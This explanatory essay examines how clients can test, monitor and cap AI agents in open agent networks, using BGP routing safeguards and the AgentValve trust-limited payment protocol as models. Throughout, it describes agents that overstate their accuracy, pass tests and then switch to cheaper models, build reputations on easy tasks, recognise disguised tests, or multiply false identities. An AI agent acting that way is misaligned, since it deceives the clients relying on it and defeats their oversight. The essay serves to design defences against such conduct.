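Suppose a test task costs 10 cents and a wrong result costs the client a dollar. If fifteen tests, costing $1.50, lead the client to replace an agent that is right 55% of the time with one that is right 92% of the time, the client saves an average of 37 cents per task and recovers the cost within five tasks. Replacing an 85% agent with the 92% one takes about 220 tests, or $22, which the client recovers after about 310 tasks. Replacing a 90% agent takes about 2,200 tests, or $220, which takes about 11,000 tasks to recover. A client with little work of one kind should therefore test only for large differences, or share the cost with others through a third-party certificate.

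Shorter tests are also less useful for routing. In one of ANTAP's trials, accuracy fell from 70% to 61% when the researchers used only a tenth of the calibration questions. The full *DecisionBench* study cost $8,824, though most of that went towards comparing the different kinds of profile.

Repeating a benchmark soon becomes expensive. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that asking one service 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year, while their one-letter check costs 14 cents. They suggest using the cheap check as an alarm, so the client would pay for a fuller investigation only after the check detected a change.

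### Re-testing and checks on real work

Under Mittal's proposal, a change of model would cancel old test results even before their expiry date. This works only if the change is announced honestly or detected by a check like Chauvin and colleagues'. Neither expiry dates nor early cancellation has had a live trial in an agent network. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes that an agent complete an example task inside trusted hardware before it can register. This would make it harder to alter the agent during the test, but one example task is weak evidence of competence.

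Continuous monitoring has been running on live model services. Chauvin and colleagues' trial is one example, and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes another, which queries services repeatedly and publishes a history of their changes. Both check for any change in behaviour but don't test whether an agent can still do a particular job.

Repeated unannounced tests of competence could fill that gap, but none of these projects has tried them on live agents. The tests would have to look like normal work and come from different accounts at irregular times. The Softaculous hijack fooled Let's Encrypt despite similar precautions, so a large enough attacker may still recognise the tests.

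A client that checks the results of real tasks doesn't need to disguise its tests, because the provider can't tell which finished tasks the client will examine. *FlyRoute* (2026) updates its profiles of agents this way, using a language model to score their answers. MetaCogAgent similarly combined stated confidence with a track record. Both depend on a judge that doesn't mistake fluent prose for a good answer.

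Such checks also take time to reveal a problem. Suppose a provider replaces a model that gets 92% of tasks right with one that gets 55% right, and the client checks one task in ten. By the time the client has checked fifteen results, the agent has done about 150 tasks and got roughly 67 of them wrong. A client that reassesses the agent after every check would usually notice sooner, but some bad work would still get through before the router reacted.

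## Limits on traffic, trust and spending

A limit restricts what one party can receive or announce. It can reduce how much bad work gets through before a check catches it, and nobody has to know whether that party's claims are true. Network operators have used such limits for decades, though some of the early ones caused harm themselves.

### Counting a neighbour's routes

A *maximum-prefix limit* caps the number of prefixes a network will accept from one neighbour. If the neighbour announces more, the router closes the BGP connection between them. DENOG's *max prefix*, a guide by German operators, suggests taking the number the neighbour publishes in PeeringDB, a public database of networks, and adding room for growth. A network's Internet provider sends it routes to the whole Internet, so the limit on that connection has to exceed the total number of prefixes on the Internet and catches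 only gross errors.

Cloudflare's *BGP security and confirmation biases* (2022) describes an error that such a limit contained. Engineers connected a new link to a provider and removed the temporary filters without adding permanent ones, so Cloudflare's router began to send every route it knew. The provider's limit closed the connection after 32 seconds, when at most 2,000 prefixes had leaked. The engineers saw that the limit was 40 below the number of prefixes Cloudflare was announcing at that site, assumed this was the whole problem and had the provider raise the limit. The connection reopened 45 minutes later, and the new limit closed it again after 7 seconds. An engineer looked for another cause only after this second closure.

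A limit on the number of routes a network accepts would very probably have stopped the AS7007 incident, because MAI's customer sent about 23,000 routes at once. Cloudflare wrote that such a limit at Verizon would have prevented the 2019 leak. A same-day analysis in *CloudFlare issues?*, a thread on the NANOG mailing list for North American network operators, concluded that Verizon apparently lacked a limit or adequate filters.

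However, Pakistan Telecom announced only one false prefix in 2008, and the Softaculous hijack also needed just one. A limit with room for growth has to let one more prefix through. The limit is also the same however much traffic each prefix attracts, although one popular /24 may attract more than thousands of others.

Closing the whole connection also cuts off the neighbour's genuine routes. In a NANOG mailing list debate, one operator complained that this makes a bad situation worse, because the connection restarts and fails again until somebody intervenes, and suggested ignoring only the surplus prefixes. Another participant replied that the limit is a "naive last resort" and that somebody should intervene, since something has clearly gone wrong. Ignoring the surplus would keep the connection open, but it would preserve whichever routes arrived first, genuine or not.

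Neighbour filters are stricter. A filter lists the prefixes a neighbour may announce, usually its own and its customers', and the router drops everything else. If PCCW had kept such a list for Pakistan Telecom, it would have dropped the announcement of YouTube's prefix. But the list has to be accurate, so filters, like origin validation, depend on records of who holds which addresses. ayuda.la's blog post *After RFC 7454* says that a fixed list of 50,000 entries doesn't scale. Rejecting every announcement more specific than a /24 needs no list, but the post points out that this doesn't stop the hijack of a /20.

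A network can use a filter and a limit together. *Inbound BGP Maximum Prefix Limits* (2023), a draft from the IETF, the main Internet standards body, recommends that routers support one limit before the filters and another after them. The first limit protects the router's memory from a flood of routes, even if the filters would reject most of them. After its leak, Cloudflare also made its routers reject all routes on any connection without a configured filter. An agent router could likewise give a new agent no tasks until somebody has set a limit for that agent.

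### Routes that change too often

*Route flap damping* suppresses routes that keep disappearing and coming back. A router keeps a penalty score for each prefix from each neighbour. By default, a Cisco router adds 1,000 points for a withdrawal and 500 for a changed path, and the score halves every 15 minutes. If the score exceeds 2,000, the router stops using the route until the score falls below 750. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a route that fails three times at two-minute intervals. The score reaches about 2,740, and the router ignores the route for more than 28 minutes.

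Mao and colleagues showed that a single failure could have the same effect. When a route disappears, routers switch to one alternative path after another before withdrawing it, and they announce each change to their neighbours. In a simple network of five interconnected routers, an outside neighbour received three different paths and then a withdrawal. Each path added 500 points and the withdrawal added 1,000, for a total of slightly less than 2,500 after decay, so the neighbour suppressed the route. Under the settings operators recommended at the time, a route that failed once and came back could stay suppressed for up to an hour.

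RIPE, a forum of European network operators, published those settings in 2001. In 2006 it advised operators to turn damping off because it did more harm than good. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) proposed higher thresholds that would catch only the worst routes. In a week of data from 2010, 3% of prefixes caused 36% of the messages at one router.

| Threshold for suppression | Prefixes suppressed during the week | Reduction in route updates |
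|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% |

Pelsser and colleagues recommended a threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. This gives up more than half of the reduction in updates, but it spares nine tenths or more of the prefixes that the old setting suppressed. They also advised manufacturers to leave the old defaults in place to avoid disrupting existing networks, so the bad settings stayed in use after the correction. In *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) found that at least 9% of the networks they measured still used damping, most of them with outdated defaults. A poster on an operators' mailing list, randy (2026), still cited that figure in March 2026.

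### A cap on what a new agent can receive

For agents, the simplest limit is a cap on the share of tasks that a new agent can get. Suppose a client has 1,000 tasks a day and an established agent that gets 90% of them right. A new agent claims 99% but gets only 55% right, so each task it takes over adds 0.35 expected failures. If the router sends it every task and the client finds out after three days, the new agent causes 3 × 1,000 × 0.35 = 1,050 extra failures. With a 5% cap, it gets 50 tasks a day and causes about 52 extra failures over the same three days.

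This assumes that detection takes three days either way. If the client instead checks one task in ten and removes the agent after fifteen checked results, the agent does 150 tasks and causes about 52 extra failures with or without the cap. The cap only spreads those failures over three days instead of less than four hours. So a cap helps most when faults take time to appear, for example when customers complain days later. It also makes thorough checking more practical, because a client that can't review 1,000 results a day may well be able to review 50. If the client checks every result from the new agent, it can remove the agent after fifteen tasks, with only about five extra failures.

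A permanent cap would hold back good newcomers, so the allowance should grow with checked results. It could double whenever an agent gets at least 16 of 20 checked tasks right. As with the earlier twenty-task test, nearly all good agents would pass a round and few weak ones would. If the client checks one task in ten, a good agent that starts with 50 tasks a day needs four days for its first doubling. The next three take two days, one day and half a day, so an agent that passes every round goes from 5% to 80% of the tasks in seven and a half days.

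The allowance must also be able to fall, because an agent can earn it honestly and then switch to a cheaper model. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could also build a reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A router could guard against this by keeping a separate allowance for each kind of task.

Counting tasks has the same weakness as counting prefixes, because one task can be worth more than a thousand others. Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting the value of transactions for low-trust agents, along with mandatory oversight. They also propose "circuit breakers" that automatically revoke an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious. The paper reports no trial of these proposals.

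A router could apply the same idea to workload and pause any agent whose share of tasks jumps from 5% to 40% within an hour. This would have caught the lying agent in the earlier ten-agent example, but a share can also jump for good reasons. When the main agent fails, its tasks move to a backup, and the router would pause the backup just when the client needs it. Flap damping had a similar flaw, because it treated the search for an alternative path as a sign of instability.

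Attackers can also exploit automatic stops. Pelsser and colleagues note that an attacker can fake route changes to get a victim's prefix suppressed, and Tomašev and colleagues list false reports of failure as a way to drive out a competitor. An operator could test a new stop rule before relying on it. For damping, Pelsser and colleagues suggest a test mode in which the router calculates which routes it would suppress but keeps using them.

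Whether anyone can enforce a cap depends on who runs the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose three tiers of system in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government. In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share a set of rules, and in the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. They argue that controls move further out of a single organisation's reach with each tier.

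A 5% cap is easy to enforce in the first tier, because one operator sees all the tasks. In the third tier, each client can cap only its own tasks. A liar could then take 5% of the tasks from each of a thousand clients and earn a substantial income, even though each client would lose little.

### Trust that extra identities can't multiply

Twenty false identities with a 5% cap each could take all of a client's tasks. The client could set one cap for all newcomers together, say 10%, but the false identities would then crowd out honest newcomers. If nineteen of the twenty newcomers are false and they all share the tasks equally, the honest one gets five tasks a day. If the client checks one task in ten, the honest newcomer would need 40 days to collect its first 20 checked results.

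*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment protocol that limits the total that an attacker's identities can take. It was a response to markets like ERC-8004, where false ratings cost almost nothing. The protocol records the most money each agent is willing to risk on each other agent, and ignores ratings and capability claims. It allows a payment only through a chain of agents in which each has enough of that limit left for the next.

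Suppose two honest agents, P and Q, are each willing to risk 10 dollars on a dishonest agent, M. M then registers four more identities and declares 1,000 dollars of trust between them. A payment from any honest agent to any of the five still has to cross the link from P to M or the one from Q to M, so at most 20 dollars can be at risk at once. In general, the maximum loss *F* at any moment satisfies

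*F* ≤ Σ (*aₑ* + *rₑ*),

where the sum covers every link *e* from an honest agent to one of the attacker's. Here *aₑ* is the link's free capacity and *rₑ* is the capacity that unfinished payments have reserved. The reservation prevents two payments from using the same capacity at the same time.

After the job, the buyer can give feedback. If Q pays M 8 dollars and reports a bad result, AgentValve permanently removes the 8 dollars of reserved capacity, and the total at risk falls from 20 dollars to 12. Neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, restores the capacity. Positive feedback restores it and adds 8 dollars of direct trust from Q to M, which raises the total to 28 dollars.

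The planner in Mittal's contract example would probably have given positive feedback, because the wrong summary looked right. Each such mistake would increase the amount the provider could take next time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit applies to risk at one moment, not to losses over time, and that unrecognised failures can lead to repeated losses. The limit also covers only the payment, which may be the smallest part of the damage if the provider misuses the contract.

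A new provider has no links, so it can buy its first one from a *TrustRoot*, an agent the system assumes to be honest. The provider pays a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives. An attacker therefore gains nothing by splitting the same amount among many identities, although each identity can later earn more trust through positive feedback.

### How AgentValve performed

Zhang and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on a network derived from six months of Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. They marked five groups of agents as attackers and added up to 10,000 false identities to each. In two comparison systems, which set payment limits by the number or value of positive ratings, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities. Under AgentValve, it never exceeded the original limit.

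This result follows from the proof, so the test mainly confirms that the prototype works as intended. The comparison systems had no defence against false identities, and a rating system that filtered reviewers would probably have done better.

The tests also covered malicious buyers, who can leave bad feedback to destroy trust between honest agents. If a payment may cross at most *H* links, attackers can destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of this trust for each dollar they have paid to honest agents. In a network built as the worst case, the damage reached this limit, which is 15 dollars per dollar paid when *H* is 16. On the Ethereum network, it averaged 3.06 dollars for the same *H*, because low-capacity links along the way limited it. The attackers' cost may be lower than their payments, since a refund returns the money but leaves the trust in place. A malicious buyer can also keep capacity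 reserved until the deadline and then reserve it again.

The limit's biggest practical problem is that it blocks many honest payments. On the Ethereum network, 44 of 100 sampled payments were impossible under any choice of paths, because there was too little trust between the two agents. With up to eight paths of ten links each, AgentValve allowed 50. The same settings allowed every payment in a much denser artificial network of 8,192 agents. Approving a payment over a single direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21, roughly three times the cost of an ordinary token transfer. That is little for a large job but too much for a task worth a few cents.

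### What limits cost honest agents and their clients

A cap also limits the benefit from a good newcomer. Suppose the new agent in the earlier example really gets 97% of tasks right. The 5% cap leaves 950 tasks a day with the agent that gets 90% right, which causes about 200 avoidable failures in three days. The same cap prevented almost 1,000 failures when the newcomer was lying. On these figures, the cap is worthwhile if more than one newcomer in six is a liar of that kind. A registry with careful entry checks might have a smaller share of liars than that, but an open one could easily have a larger share.

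Caps tend to favour established agents, which already have the track record that newcomers need time to build. If established agents know this, they have less reason to improve. A client could reserve a fixed share of its tasks for newcomers, though it would have to accept more failures. The share would guarantee newcomers as a group some work and limit how much any one of them could receive.

Limits can also slow recovery when a good agent fails. Suppose the main agent handles 800 of the 1,000 daily tasks and four newcomers are capped at 50 each. If the main agent goes offline and the caps stay in place, no agent can take its 800 tasks. The router could raise the caps in an emergency, but an attacker could then disable the main agent to get more tasks. Tomašev and colleagues propose naming a backup agent in the contract before work starts, which would let the client test the backup in advance.

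Quick reassignment also has risks, because a task may bounce between barely qualified agents, or one failure may set off many others. To reduce these risks, Tomašev and colleagues propose waiting periods before agents can bid again, smaller changes in reputation and higher fees for frequent reassignment. The history of flap damping suggests the exact settings will matter a lot, and nobody can yet base them on data from live agent markets.

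Some tasks are too risky for any percentage cap. One contract may contain a secret worth more than all of the client's other work that year, and a 5% cap doesn't stop the router from sending that contract to the liar. For such tasks, the client can give every unfamiliar agent an allowance of zero. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents in high-stakes fields get access only while a task lasts and, where appropriate, only after a person approves it. If an irreversible task fails, they want the system to stop at once or call in a person, but by then the agent may already have read the secret.
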